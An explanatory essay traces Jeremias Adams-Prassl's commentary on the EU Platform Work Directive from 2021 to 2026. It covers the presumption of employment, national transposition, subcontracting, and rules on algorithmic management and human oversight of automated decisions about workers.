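# Jeremias Adams-Prassl on the EU Platform Work Directive, 2021 to 2026

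## Platform work, the proposed law and Adams-Prassl's first verdict, to December 2021

The Platform Work Directive, formally Directive (EU) 2024/2831, is a European Union law on the working conditions of people who find paid work through apps and websites such as Uber or Deliveroo. It mainly covers whether these people are employees or self-employed, and how platforms may use software to manage them. The European Commission proposed it in December 2021 and the EU adopted it in October 2024. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, professor of law at the University of Oxford, has commented on it since the week of the proposal, mostly with co-authors.

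### Platform work and algorithmic management

A courier, for example, may deliver restaurant meals by bicycle for a company that runs an app. The company is a digital labour platform, a business that uses an app or website to organise paid work by individuals at a customer's request. The app offers her an order, shows her the fee, tracks her position and collects the customer's rating. Her contract describes her as self-employed. If the facts of her work make her an employee in law, she has been misclassified and misses out on the minimum wage, limits on working time, paid leave and better accident and sickness cover that an employee can claim.

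This courier takes her orders from software instead of a supervisor. This is called algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor workers and to make or support decisions about them, from hiring to dismissal. The practice also makes misclassification harder to see. The European Commission wrote in its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) that algorithmic management "conceals the existence of subordination and control" by the platform. A courier who never hears from a boss looks independent, even if the fee formula and the threat of a blocked account leave her little choice about how she works.

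The Commission counted over 28 million people working through platforms in the EU in 2021. Nine in ten platforms classified them as self-employed. The Commission thought this was correct for most of them, but cited an estimate that up to 5.5 million, roughly a fifth, were at risk of misclassification. It expected the number of people working through platforms to reach 43 million by 2025. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) gives about 43 million as the current number. This is probably the old forecast and not a new count, since the Council, which represents the national governments, still wrote of "more than 28 million" in *Platform workers* (2024), its press release on the directive's adoption. Simet and Bacciarelli also describe how platform work has spread from food delivery and ride-hailing into cleaning, care work and translation.

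### What a directive is, and the path of this one

A directive binds the member states, and each must write its rules into national law, a step called transposition. Our courier would normally rely on that national law. The proposal set only minimum standards, so states could give platform workers more protection, but they could not use the directive as a reason to lower the protection they already gave.

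Trade unions and employers' organisations disagreed over whether the EU should act. The unions asked for a directive that presumed employment and put the burden of proof on platforms. Employers' organisations accepted that misclassification and working conditions needed attention, but wanted each country to deal with them case by case. The Commission answered that national action had already produced more than 100 court decisions and 15 administrative ones on employment status, with varying results, though most favoured reclassifying people as workers. It added that governments competing for platforms' investment might hesitate to enforce their own labour law.

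The main dates are these:

- **9 December 2021:** the Commission adopts the proposal.
- **2023:** Parliament endorses a negotiating position on 2 February, the Council settles its own on 12 June, and the two reach an informal compromise on 13 December, according to European Sources Online's *Proposal for a Directive on improving working conditions in platform work*.
- **11 March 2024:** the Council agrees to the final compromise. Jacqueson and Barrio, legal scholars at the University of Copenhagen writing that April, called this a surprise: a blocking minority had held the law up until Greece and Estonia stopped abstaining and voted in favour.
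- **24 April 2024:** Parliament approves the text by 554 votes to 56, with 24 abstentions, on the count in the European Parliament's *Improving working conditions of persons working through digital labour platforms* (2024).
- **14 October 2024:** the Council adopts the Directive.
- **2 December 2026:** the deadline for transposition, which all but four member states missed, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

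### Article 22 of the GDPR

Before the Directive, the courier's main protection against decisions by software came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). As a regulation, it applies in member states without having to be written into national law. Article 22 gives everyone the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

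Suppose that fraud-detection software closes the courier's account overnight and nobody at the company looks at the case. She has lost her income, so the right not to face a solely automated decision seems to apply. But Article 22 allows such a decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. The contract exception matters a good deal in platform work, because every courier has a contract and a platform can argue that no human staff could match thousands of riders to thousands of orders. If the platform relies on contract or consent, the courier can't avoid the automated decision, but the platform must let her obtain human intervention, put her point of view and contest the decision.

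The word "solely" creates a second difficulty, since a platform can place an employee between the software and the decision and say that a human decided. Courts can examine whether the human involvement was real. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The Commission saw further limits in 2021. It can be hard to say which decisions are significant enough to be covered. Closing an account surely is, but it is less clear whether sending one lucrative order to another worker is. The GDPR also gives its rights to individuals, with no role for trade unions or labour inspectors.

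The contract exception may also widen. Under a Commission proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even where a human could have taken it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the proposal in *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026).

### Adams-Prassl's earlier work

Adams-Prassl had set out what he thought was old and new about platforms before the proposal, in *Humans as a Service* (2018), a book on the gig economy, the market for short jobs that workers get through apps. Its central claim, which Václav Janeček quotes in *A Book Review*, for the Oxford Faculty of Law, is that "most gig-economy work falls within the scope of employment law". Adams-Prassl argues that platforms present themselves as marketplaces but often act like traditional employers. In *The algorithmic boss*, a profile by the Oxford Faculty of Law, he says, "From a legal perspective, there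 was nothing novel there". Some employers had long disguised their staff as self-employed, and the new element was apps that could control workers very tightly.

On this diagnosis, misclassification mostly calls for enforcing existing law, because employment law has long had ways to disregard a false label. Control by software may need new rules, though Adams-Prassl insists on first applying existing discrimination and privacy law, then legislating for the gaps that remain.

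Janeček found the book's case against treating all gig workers alike convincing, but its evidence weaker. For instance, it drew general conclusions from the share of Uber drivers still active after a year, although the data covered only American drivers who had started in the first half of 2013. He also thought the book left some doubt about who is responsible for a worker's rights when no single company performs all the functions of an employer. The 2021 proposal did not fully remove that doubt, because it called for clear identification of the party with the employer's obligations but left the method to national law.

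Since 2021 most of Adams-Prassl's work on the Directive has come out of iManage, an Oxford project on algorithmic management and employment law. The European Research Council funded it from April 2021 to March 2026, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *iMANAGE*. The group included Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, Halefom Abraha, Six Silberman and Sangh Rakshita. They judged the law partly as participants in the legislative process. Adams-Prassl spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's employment committee on 2 December 2021, a week before the proposal, and the University of Oxford's *Regulating algorithmic management to ensure a fairer future for workers* credits the team with assisting legislators as the Directive was developed and negotiated.

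### The proposal's four substantive chapters

The chapter on employment status contained a presumption of employment, a rule that treats a person as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It applied where the platform controlled the work in at least two of five listed ways. The Commission expected this and related measures to get between 1.72 and 4.1 million people recognised as workers, and to cost platforms up to €4.5 billion a year. Those earning less than the minimum wage could gain up to €1,800 a year in pay, but the average gain was only €121 per reclassified worker, so much of the benefit would have to come from leave, insurance and other employee rights.

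Under the chapter on algorithmic management, platforms would have to tell people about automated systems that monitored them or took significant decisions about them, have humans monitor the effects of those systems, and explain important decisions and review them on request. Most of this also covered the genuinely self-employed, because the Commission relied on the treaty article on personal data, which covers everybody, as well as the one on working conditions, which lets the EU legislate only for workers.

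The transparency chapter was meant to help the authorities, who often did not know which platforms operated in their country. Platforms that were employers had to declare the work in the state where people did it. All platforms had to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people regularly worked through them, their status and the standard terms of their contracts, and update this information at least every six months.

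The enforcement chapter would give people a right to redress, including compensation, and protect them from dismissal or other retaliation for using their rights. If a courier presented facts suggesting a retaliatory dismissal, the platform would generally have to prove another reason. Data protection authorities would enforce most of the rules on algorithmic management and could impose fines up to the ceiling in Article 83(5) of the GDPR.

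### "A promising step"

The Oxford Faculty of Law lists a first comment by Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth on 9 December 2021, the day of the proposal, and a fuller one on 14 December. The second, *The EU's Proposed Platform Work Directive* (2021), on Verfassungsblog, has the subtitle "A Promising Step". Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl called their conclusion tentative, but they described the proposal as a "welcome and decisive step" towards better conditions in the gig economy.

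They liked the presumption because it made employment the default and cut through the complexity that platforms' lawyers had created. They added that its effect would be hard to predict because each country has its own court procedures. They also approved of regulating algorithmic management as well as employment status, although they regretted that the rules on algorithmic management covered only platforms and not other employers.

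Another reason was that the proposal set data rules specific to employment, as Article 88 of the GDPR allows, and left member states free to go further. Spiros Simitis, a pioneer of data protection, had argued in the 1990s that general data rules do not suit employment. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl contrasted the proposal with the AI Act, then also a draft, which they read as affecting employment through general rules while preventing member states from adding their own.

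They gave most space to collective rights. Platforms would have to give workers' representatives, on request, a description of their automated systems, including the main factors behind the systems' decisions and the weight of each. Platforms would also have to inform and consult the representatives before introducing such systems or changing them substantially. The representatives could bring in an expert, and the platform would pay if it had more than 500 workers in the country and the cost was proportionate. Only employees had the right to consultation, so if our courier were truly self-employed, she would still have the right to information about the software but no say, through this route, in its introduction. On the same day, the Commission also published draft guidelines on collective bargaining by the self-employed, for whom competition law is an obstacle.

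Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl used a Dutch case to show why representatives needed information of their own. Drivers had asked Uber for their personal data under the GDPR, and Uber argued that the requests were an abuse of rights because a union had coordinated them. The Amsterdam court rejected this argument on 11 March 2021. According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, the court held that a person need not give a reason for such a request, and that the union's wish to gather evidence against platforms did not make the requests abusive. The App Drivers & Couriers Union celebrated a historic victory over Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, but the drivers got rather little in the Uber access case. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, the court ordered Uber to hand over anonymised data on ratings and refused everything else as too imprecise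 or as a breach of passengers' privacy.

The case supports their point, mainly because the drivers obtained so little even after defeating Uber's argument. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl expected the proposal to "cut through specious conflicts of this type". That seems right for a union that wants to know how a rating system works in general, but a union checking whether the system treated a particular driver correctly would still have to request that driver's data under the GDPR.

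Couriers have no shared workplace where they might meet, so the proposal would also require platforms to let them contact one another, and let representatives contact them, through the app or something equally effective, without monitoring the messages. Representatives could bring or support claims for several workers at once, with the workers' approval, which would help people who cannot afford a case or fear reprisals.

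Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl also listed, without assessing it, a new power for public bodies to order platforms to disclose evidence. Under the Commission's draft, national courts could also demand confidential material. The power is useful because most of the proof that a platform controls its couriers is on the platform's own servers. But the draft limited it to disputes about employment status, so a courier who accepted that she was self-employed and only wanted her account back could not use it. She would have to rely on the platform's written reasons and whatever disclosure her national courts otherwise allowed.

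## The presumption of employment, from the 2021 test to national laws in 2026

Under the 2021 proposal, the courier's status would have depended first on how the platform ran its service, whatever her contract called her. Article 4 of the draft, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)762* (2024) reproduces, listed five signs of control:

1. The platform sets the pay or puts an upper limit on it.
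2. It has binding rules on appearance, on conduct towards customers or on how to do the work.
3. It supervises the work or checks the quality of the results, including electronically.
4. It restricts people's freedom to organise their work, for example to choose their hours, refuse tasks or send a substitute.
5. It restricts their ability to build up their own customers or to work for anyone else.

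Two of the five signs were enough for the presumption to apply. Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl's Verfassungsblog post gives the example of a platform that caps pay and enforces a dress code. If our courier can earn at most €5 per delivery and has to wear the company's jacket, the first two signs are present and the law treats her as an employee. At this stage it doesn't matter that she chooses her own hours and also rides for a competitor. Dropping the jacket rule would probably not help the platform, because the app tracks her position and collects ratings, which is the third sign.

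The platform could still rebut the presumption in court or before an authority. It would have to prove that the relationship was not employment under the country's law, collective agreements or practice, taking into account the case law of the EU's Court of Justice. It might show, for instance, that the courier regularly sends a friend in her place, turns down most orders without consequences and runs a delivery business of her own. The presumption would stay in force during the case. The courier could also rebut it herself if she preferred to be self-employed, and the platform would then have to hand over the relevant information.

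Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl's doubt about national procedure applies here, because the same two signs could lead to a quick order from a labour inspectorate in one country and to years of litigation in another. The draft's wording on the employer raised a different problem. It referred to "the party" with an employer's obligations, in the singular, and defined platform work as work under a contract with the platform. If our courier has a contract with a small fleet company but the app sets her fee and sends her orders, two companies share an employer's functions, and the draft may not have covered her.

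### Uber's warning and the reply of September 2023

On 20 September 2023, while Parliament and the Council were negotiating the final text, the Financial Times reported a warning from Uber. The company said the proposal could force it to close its ride-hailing service in hundreds of EU cities and raise prices by as much as 40%. It also expected 50 to 70% fewer work opportunities for drivers. Silberman, Adams-Prassl, Abraha and Rakshita answered in two posts, the Oxford Business Law Blog's *Shutting Down Uber?* and *Doth the Platform Protest Too Much?*

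Their main argument was that the proposal would not force Uber to reclassify anybody, because it shifted the burden of proof without changing the legal definition of an employee. A driver who thinks she is an employee normally has to prove it, and much of the evidence is in software she cannot inspect. Under the proposal, Uber would have to prove that she was truly self-employed. On this view, the proposal posed little risk to a platform whose drivers really were independent.

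This is correct about the text, but a change of procedure can still change many outcomes. If the evidence about a driver is evenly balanced, she loses under the old rule and wins under the new one, even though the definition of an employee is the same. Most drivers also never sue, and the authorities would have applied the presumption to some of them. Agence Europe reported in 2021 that all national authorities, including social security bodies, would treat a platform that met two of the criteria as an employer. The Commission also assumed large-scale reclassification in its forecast. Uber therefore had good reason to think that it would have to employ many more drivers, even if the proposal did not explicitly require it to.

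The four authors gave a better answer in their second post, arguing that many of these drivers were already employees. They quoted the labour lawyer Antonio Aloisi, who had written in 2022 of the "nearly unanimous recognition" of employment by then, at least in the EU. They also cited the London tribunal that had rejected Uber's description of its drivers as self-employed, though it found them to be "workers", a category in British law between employee and self-employed. Competition law supported the same conclusion. Under it, an independent business is expected to set its own prices, so a platform that sets all the fares centrally will find it hard to present its drivers as independent businesses. If the drivers were employees all along, part of any price rise would be the cost of obeying existing law, which competitors with employed staff already pay.

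None of this shows that Uber's figures were wrong. According to the first post, the second would explore the predicted fall in work opportunities, but the second contains no estimate of its own. The platforms' economic argument is also reasonable. A company that has to pay drivers for waiting as well as driving will probably let fewer of them log on in quiet hours. The loss would fall mostly on people who drive for a few hours alongside another job, and according to the preamble of the adopted text, most people who work through platforms have another job or source of income. Some genuinely self-employed drivers would still show two signs of control, and the platform would bear the cost of proving their status. BusinessEurope (2022), the European employers' federation, accepted that an EU law could be useful, but wanted one that favoured neither status and did not interfere with national powers.

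Uber's spokesperson said that in Germany and Spain, other companies already employed the drivers who worked through Uber. Ride-hailing can evidently survive with employed drivers, though we can't tell from this in how many cities or at what price. The Commission also expected some platforms to change their terms so that they could keep working with freelancers. That would be good for drivers if the new terms really gave them more freedom.

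### What became of the three suggestions

Silberman, Adams-Prassl, Abraha and Rakshita called the proposal "already impressive" and suggested three changes.

They wanted the negotiators to consider removing the list of signs of control, so that the presumption would cover everyone who worked through a digital labour platform. If the list stayed, they thought the platform should have to prove that it did not meet the criteria. Eva Kocher, a German legal scholar, had argued that the signs were unnecessary and might create loopholes. Parliament also wanted a presumption without conditions. The Council wanted the presumption to require three of seven signs, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Implementing the Presumption of Employment of the Platform Work Directive*, a 2025 legal blog post.

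The negotiators deleted the list but replaced it with another condition. Under Article 5 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the presumption applies "where facts indicating direction and control" are found, in accordance with national law, collective agreements or practice. The platform has to disprove employment only after such facts are found, and the article doesn't require it to disprove direction and control at the start. So our courier still faces a first hurdle, which the four authors had wanted to remove or shift to the platform.

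They next suggested that a lead firm, which controls the work while a smaller company employs the workers, should perhaps have an employer's duties if the smaller company has hardly any other clients and cannot negotiate its prices. In that case, they argued, the two may in effect be a single business. They asked for careful research and, if necessary, further rules, with the German Supply Chain Act as a possible model. Niebler had raised the same problem that July in *Tilting at Windmills?* on Verfassungsblog, whose subtitle called on the EU to close loopholes created through subcontracting.

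The adopted text partly achieves this. Article 3 entitles people who have a contract with an intermediary to the same level of protection under the Directive as people who contract with the platform directly. Member states must set up suitable mechanisms, including, "where appropriate", joint and several liability, which would let our courier claim all her unpaid wages from either company. The wording on the employer now reads "the party or parties". But a courier already employed by a subcontractor gains little from a presumption that she is an employee. She mainly needs to know who pays her if the subcontractor doesn't, and the Directive leaves most of that to national law.

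The last suggestion was to check that the definition of a digital labour platform covered every kind of platform, and the result was mixed. The adopted definition no longer requires a "commercial" service, and the preamble mentions platforms that receive the work themselves, as can happen when people label data online. But a platform now counts only if it uses automated systems to monitor people or to take or support decisions about them. A cleaning agency that takes bookings on its website and has a dispatcher ring the cleaners could have fallen under the draft, but it falls outside the adopted text if it uses no such systems.

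### Watered down, or a workable compromise

Fortune (2024) reported that the final deal left the most important decisions to the member states, which is why Jacqueson and Barrio called the presumption "watered-down". Each country chooses the conditions, so platforms will face different rules in different countries. States also need not apply the presumption in tax and social security cases, which could reduce the extra public revenue of up to €3.98 billion that the Commission had expected. Jacqueson and Barrio feared that people would now litigate over the presumption as well as their status. But they thought the duty to have a presumption was clear enough for national courts, and eventually the Court of Justice, to enforce.

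Two other changes weaken the text. The article no longer includes the draft's rule that the presumption stays in force during a challenge, and the preamble now states that the presumption should not lead to automatic reclassification.

Aloisi and Valerio De Stefano, also a labour lawyer, defended the result in Social Europe's *'Gig' workers in Europe* in March 2024. They thought the open wording could work better than the Commission's list, because a platform can redesign its app to avoid a list, whereas "direction and control" can cover methods not yet invented. The Commission had noted in 2021 that platforms adapted their business models after court rulings. Aloisi and De Stefano admitted that governments close to the platforms might be more lenient, and that much would depend on the national laws.

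The Wolters Kluwer post makes a sharper objection, which applies to the old list and to much of what states may now write. A presumption helps if a person can prove an easy fact and the court then assumes a harder one. But if our courier proves that the platform fixes her pay, punishes her for refusing orders and forbids her to send a substitute, in many countries she has already proved that she is an employee, and the presumption adds nothing. A national law that requires "direction and control" in the ordinary sense could fail in the same way. The post recommends a presumption without conditions, or one that depends on facts much easier to prove than employment itself.

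This objection seems right, and the Directive gives it some legal force. National presumptions must be effective, make the procedure easier for workers and not add to their burden. A state that merely repeats its existing test of employment would arguably breach these requirements, though a court would have to decide.

Spain offers the best evidence on how an open presumption works in practice. Its Rider Law of 2021 presumes that delivery couriers are employees and, much like the Directive, uses general criteria of organisation, direction and control. EUobserver reported that some companies changed their practices, but Glovo, the largest, kept using self-employed riders. Social Europe's *EU pushes to reclassify platform workers, but how will platforms react?* found that the platform it studied had changed its operations in ways that hardly affected its control over riders. A year after the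 law took effect, the company had still not paid a penalty. Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The open wording did not stop Glovo from using self-employed riders for years, so inspections and fines probably matter more than the choice between a list and a general formula. The Directive requires inspections, training and guidance for the authorities, and it obliges an authority to act when it suspects misclassification.

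Adams-Prassl's view of the final wording is harder to establish. vLex's *The Platform Work Directive* (2024), a publisher's summary of a talk by Adams-Prassl, describes a status test based on factual signs of control, which states may interpret in line with EU principles. It does not record whether Adams-Prassl considers this test sufficient. The 2023 posts suggest a preference for something stronger, but they were written before the compromise.

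### National laws at the deadline

Four member states met the deadline (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia), according to an EUobserver count that Haász (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three on 1 December, without Lithuania. According to Haász, about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the Directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status.

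Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. France's labour minister had said France would be late. The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). If they do not, the Court of Justice can fine them. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

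The delay matters to our courier because, under settled EU case law, a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. If her country is late, she can't rely directly on Article 5 against the platform. Her court has to interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as it can, but that may not be enough. Even where the new presumption applies, it covers only the period from 2 December 2026, so the older law still governs claims about earlier years.

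Several countries had presumptions of their own before the deadline. The Wolters Kluwer post describes these, as they stood in March 2025:

| Country | Who can use it | What the worker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Platform workers | Three of eight signs of legal or economic dependence, or two of the last five |
| Portugal | Platform workers | Two of six signs |
| Spain | Delivery couriers | Organisation, direction and control |
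| Netherlands | Workers in general | Three months in a row of work for the same party, either weekly or for at least 20 hours a month |
| Greece | Workers in general | Nine months in a row of personal work, only or mainly for one employer |

The Dutch and Greek rules largely avoid the problem of proof, because a courier can use her payment records to show how long and how often she has worked. If she has ridden for one app every week for five months, she can use the Dutch presumption without proving control, but she would have to wait four more months in Greece. The post recommends keeping such rules and adding a presumption based on direction and control.

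Greece also had the opposite presumption, that platform workers were self-employed if their contracts gave them certain freedoms. The post describes this presumption as incompatible with the Directive and predicts that it will become unenforceable at the deadline. That prediction may be too confident for a dispute between a courier and a private company, for the reason just given.

Stawiska reports that unions warn some countries plan to weaken their existing labour laws. Governments are not allowed to use the Directive as a reason for such cuts, but they could present them as a separate reform. According to Delano, Uber responded to the 2024 compromise by asking for national laws that protect workers "while maintaining the independence they prefer". The dispute of 2023 has therefore moved to the national parliaments.

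### Subcontracting in German food delivery

Germany is a useful test of Uber's warning because its large food delivery platforms have generally relied on employed riders. The service has continued, but some of the employment has moved to subcontractors. The Fairwork study *The Regulatory Implications of Subcontracting Practices in Germany's Location-Based Platforms* describes how subcontracting lets platforms present themselves as mere intermediaries while other companies take over tasks such as administering the workforce.

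In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call subcontracting a structural problem of German food delivery. When they wrote in November, the Bundesrat, which represents the German state governments, had already seen an "urgent need for action" and called on the federal government to present a draft law before the deadline. The Bundesrat suggested that platforms be required to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would be "really helpful".

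The model for a ban on subcontractors in food delivery is the German meat industry, which has had one since 2020, as Sell (2026) explains in *Die Essenslieferdienste waren auf der Tagesordnung im Bundesrat*. Sell also cites Fairwork, which rated seven platforms in Germany in 2025, including Lieferando, Wolt and Uber Eats, and found that conditions had worsened on all five of its principles, from pay to representation. According to heise online's *Criminal allegations*, labour minister Bärbel Bas was also considering a ban after reporters from the broadcaster RBB uncovered criminal structures among delivery subcontractors. Bas called direct employment the "only chance" of more transparency and security for the riders.

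The German experience counts partly against both sides of the 2023 dispute. Uber had warned of closures, but German food delivery has carried on with employed riders. The argument about the burden of proof does not help these riders much, though, because their employee status is often not in question. Their difficulty is that the company with the money and the software is not the one that signed their contract. The suggestion on lead firms now looks the most important of the three that Silberman, Adams-Prassl, Abraha and Rakshita made, and the Directive took it up only in part.

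Dismissals in Poland may give some support to Uber's prediction about jobs. Euronews' *Wegen Arbeitsreform* (2026) reported in July that the Polish counterpart of Lieferando was dismissing 5,000 couriers, apparently because of a labour reform. Poland was not among the four states that met the deadline, so the Directive's presumption probably did not directly cause the dismissals, although the company may have acted in advance. The dismissals would also be weaker evidence if many of the couriers went on to ride for a subcontractor or a competitor. The Commission must review the Directive by 2 December 2029, with particular attention to intermediaries and the effectiveness of the presumption.

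## Proposals for stronger rules on algorithmic management, 2022 and 2023

Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl welcomed the proposal's rules on algorithmic management in December 2021. Over the next sixteen months, they and their colleagues found gaps in these rules and drew up a broader set for all employers.

### What Articles 6, 7 and 8 required

Article 6 of the proposal mainly required platforms to give workers information. By our courier's first working day, the platform would have to give her a document identifying the automated systems that monitored her and those that took or supported significant decisions about her. The document would also list the kinds of decision, the main factors behind them and the weight of each, and the grounds on which the platform could block her account or refuse to pay her. If the app favoured couriers who accepted most offers, for example, the platform would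 have to say so. The preamble let platforms keep the detailed workings of their algorithms secret, but they could not use this as a reason to withhold everything.

Under the same article, a platform could process only personal data that was "intrinsically connected to and strictly necessary for" performing the contract. It could not process data on the courier's emotional state or private conversations, and it could use health data only under certain exceptions in the GDPR. It could not collect data while she was neither working nor offering to work.

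Article 7 required platforms to evaluate regularly how individual automated decisions affected working conditions, and to assign enough people to this task. These people needed the training and authority to do it, and platforms could not punish them for overriding the software. A separate paragraph on health and safety required platforms to assess the risks of their systems, including stress, and banned any use that put workers under "undue pressure".

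Article 8 applied after a decision had been made. Suppose the app suspends our courier's account because it has recorded ten late deliveries. The platform would have to give her written reasons and a contact person to discuss them with. If she was not satisfied, she could request a review, and the platform would have to reply within a week, or two weeks for smaller firms if the member state allowed it. If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform would have to reverse it or, if that was impossible, compensate her. All this applied even if software had only supported a human decision, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated decisions.

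The Commission extended most of these rights to the self-employed because automated systems affect their conditions and earnings similarly. The self-employed would have all of Article 6, the monitoring rules in Article 7 and, in general, Article 8. They would not have the right to consultation in Article 9 or the health and safety paragraph of Article 7, although Kelly-Lyth and Adams-Prassl's Verfassungsblog post described Articles 6 and 7 as applying to everyone. Article 8 excluded "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, who are roughly self-employed people offering services to consumers through an online intermediary. A courier in this group would have to rely on that regulation's safeguards.

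### The missing human in the loop

In May 2022 Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth suggested changes to these articles in *Finetuning the EU's Platform Work Directive*, a post on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs. They distinguished three forms of human oversight by their position relative to the "loop", the process that turns data into a decision:

- A human above the loop looks at the effects of the whole system, for instance whether it gives older couriers fewer orders.
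- A human after the loop reviews an individual decision once the software has made it.
- A human in the loop takes part in the decision before it has any effect.

Articles 7 and 8 of the proposal provided for the first two. The three authors particularly liked Article 8 because it gave a clear right to an explanation, whereas lawyers had long disputed whether the GDPR gave one. But the proposal did not require a human in the loop, and the authors argued that the GDPR would not fill this gap.

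Their argument starts from Article 6 of the proposal, which allowed a platform to process only data strictly necessary for performing its contract with the courier. Article 22 of the GDPR makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary for performing a contract. Any automated system that was lawful under the proposal would therefore meet the condition for the exception. The system could then make decisions without human involvement, including the decision to dismiss the courier. A strict limit on data would have helped platforms to automate, which the three authors called a "slightly strange outcome".

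The argument doesn't quite follow, because Article 6 was about whether the platform needed the data, while the exception in Article 22 depends on whether it needs the automated decision. A platform clearly needs our courier's delivery records to pay her, but that doesn't mean it needs software to dismiss her, since a manager could read the same records. The three authors themselves accepted that platforms would find many significant decisions hard to justify as necessary. The courier would also keep her right under the GDPR to demand human intervention afterwards.

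Still, a platform with thousands of couriers could plausibly make the case in court, and the courier would have no income while the court decided. The Commission's pending proposal to widen the contract exception would also weaken the objection about the manager. This uncertainty seems reason enough for an explicit rule on dismissal, even if the Commission's proposal would not have made automated dismissal lawful in every case.

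Abraha, Adams-Prassl and Kelly-Lyth did not want a human in every decision, because that would destroy the value of automation. An app that assigns thousands of orders in an evening can't wait for a manager to approve each one. Adams-Prassl's *Should we ban automated decisions?* (2025) takes this doubt further and questions whether a general right to a human decision should exist at all. In 2022, the three authors recommended these amendments:

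1. Platforms should document their assessments under Article 7, review them by a fixed deadline and show them to workers, representatives and authorities on request. "Regular" monitoring was vague, and the GDPR's own impact assessments had suffered from a lack of transparency and of clear dates for review.
2. A human should take part in every decision to terminate a worker. The authors wanted to add fully automated termination to the redlines in Article 6, meaning its outright bans.
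3. Another redline should stop platforms from predicting whether people will exercise their legal rights, for example by joining a union. The authors thought this was about as harmful as the practices that Article 6 already banned.
4. The ban on undue pressure should move from Article 7 to Article 6. In Article 7 it was part of the health and safety rules, so it did not protect people without an employment relationship, and misclassified workers might miss out.

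The last amendment is the least straightforward. The Commission had deliberately left out the self-employed because it regarded health and safety rights as specific to workers under EU law. Its power to protect the self-employed came from data protection, so a ban on undue pressure that covered them would probably have had to be worded as a limit on the use of data. But the amendment addressed a real practical problem, since a misclassified courier who has to prove her status first may ride under unsafe time limits for years before the ban helps her.

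That October, Veale, Silberman and Binns (2022), in *Fortifying the Algorithmic Management Provisions in the Proposed Platform Work Directive*, also found the provisions well drafted on the whole, but expected fierce lobbying against them. They wanted a clearer standard for the people who review automated decisions. The lack of one is a real weakness of Article 8. If a reviewer only checks whether the software followed its own rules, our courier's suspension will stand even if ten late deliveries is an absurd limit for someone who works in heavy traffic. Veale and colleagues also pointed out a tension between monitoring a system's effects on workers and limiting the data that platforms collect. For instance, to find out whether an app disadvantages disabled couriers, someone has to know which couriers are disabled.

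### The Blueprint of 2023

In April 2023 Adams-Prassl, Abraha, Kelly-Lyth, Silberman and Rakshita published *Regulating algorithmic management: A blueprint* in the European Labour Law Journal. The blueprint was meant for all employers, so it also addressed the earlier complaint that the proposal covered only platforms. They did not think every new technology needs a new law. For example, they thought the existing ban on direct discrimination could deal with many kinds of biased algorithm. But they found two gaps in existing law.

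One problem was a combination of privacy harms and unequal information. Employers can gather intimate data about their workers all day, while the workers know little about what is collected or how it is used. An employer who can tell which workers are most likely to leave can pay them more, so those who can't easily change jobs end up with less. Badly designed targets can also lead workers to ignore safety rules. For example, a courier whose score depends on speed has a reason to ride through red lights.

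The other gap was a loss of human agency, which affects managers as well as workers. Most firms buy this software from outside vendors, and their managers may not fully control or understand it. It then becomes unclear who is responsible, because employment law attaches duties to the employer's decisions, but the vendor has partly shaped them.

The Blueprint sets out eight policy options to address these gaps. It proposes adding humans "before the loop", who would take part in decisions about a system before the employer starts using it. The table compares the options with the 2021 proposal.

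| Option | 2021 proposal, for platforms | Blueprint, for all employers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Redlines | Bans on certain uses of personal data | Also bans on harmful purposes, whatever the data |
| 2. Legal grounds | Data strictly necessary for the contract | Contract, legal duty or vital interests, if the system is proportionate |
| 3. Notice to individuals | By the first working day, on substantial changes and on request | From the job application onwards, and at least once a year |
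| 4. Information for representatives | On request | Continuously, including individual data if the worker consents |
| 5. Humans in the loop | No requirement | No dismissal by software alone |
| 6. Humans after the loop | Explanation and review of significant decisions | The same for any decision that software takes or supports |
| 7. Humans before the loop | Consultation on new systems and substantial changes | Also on development, purchase and configuration |
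| 8. Humans above the loop | Regular monitoring | Yearly impact assessment, published without confidential details |

#### Banning purposes as well as types of data

The Blueprint goes furthest beyond the proposal in its redlines. Whole Foods, an American supermarket chain, used software to give each of hundreds of stores a unionisation "risk score". The GDPR gives special protection to data about union membership, but that protection might not cover a prediction that somebody will organise. A company that closes a whole store because of its score may have used only anonymous, aggregated data, to which the GDPR doesn't apply. The proposal had the same weakness, because its bans covered only personal data.

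The five authors would therefore ban employers from using data of any kind to predict whether workers will exercise their rights, to persuade them not to, or to manipulate them emotionally. If a platform worked out in which districts couriers were most likely to strike and cut bonuses there, it would break this rule even if it could not identify a single courier.

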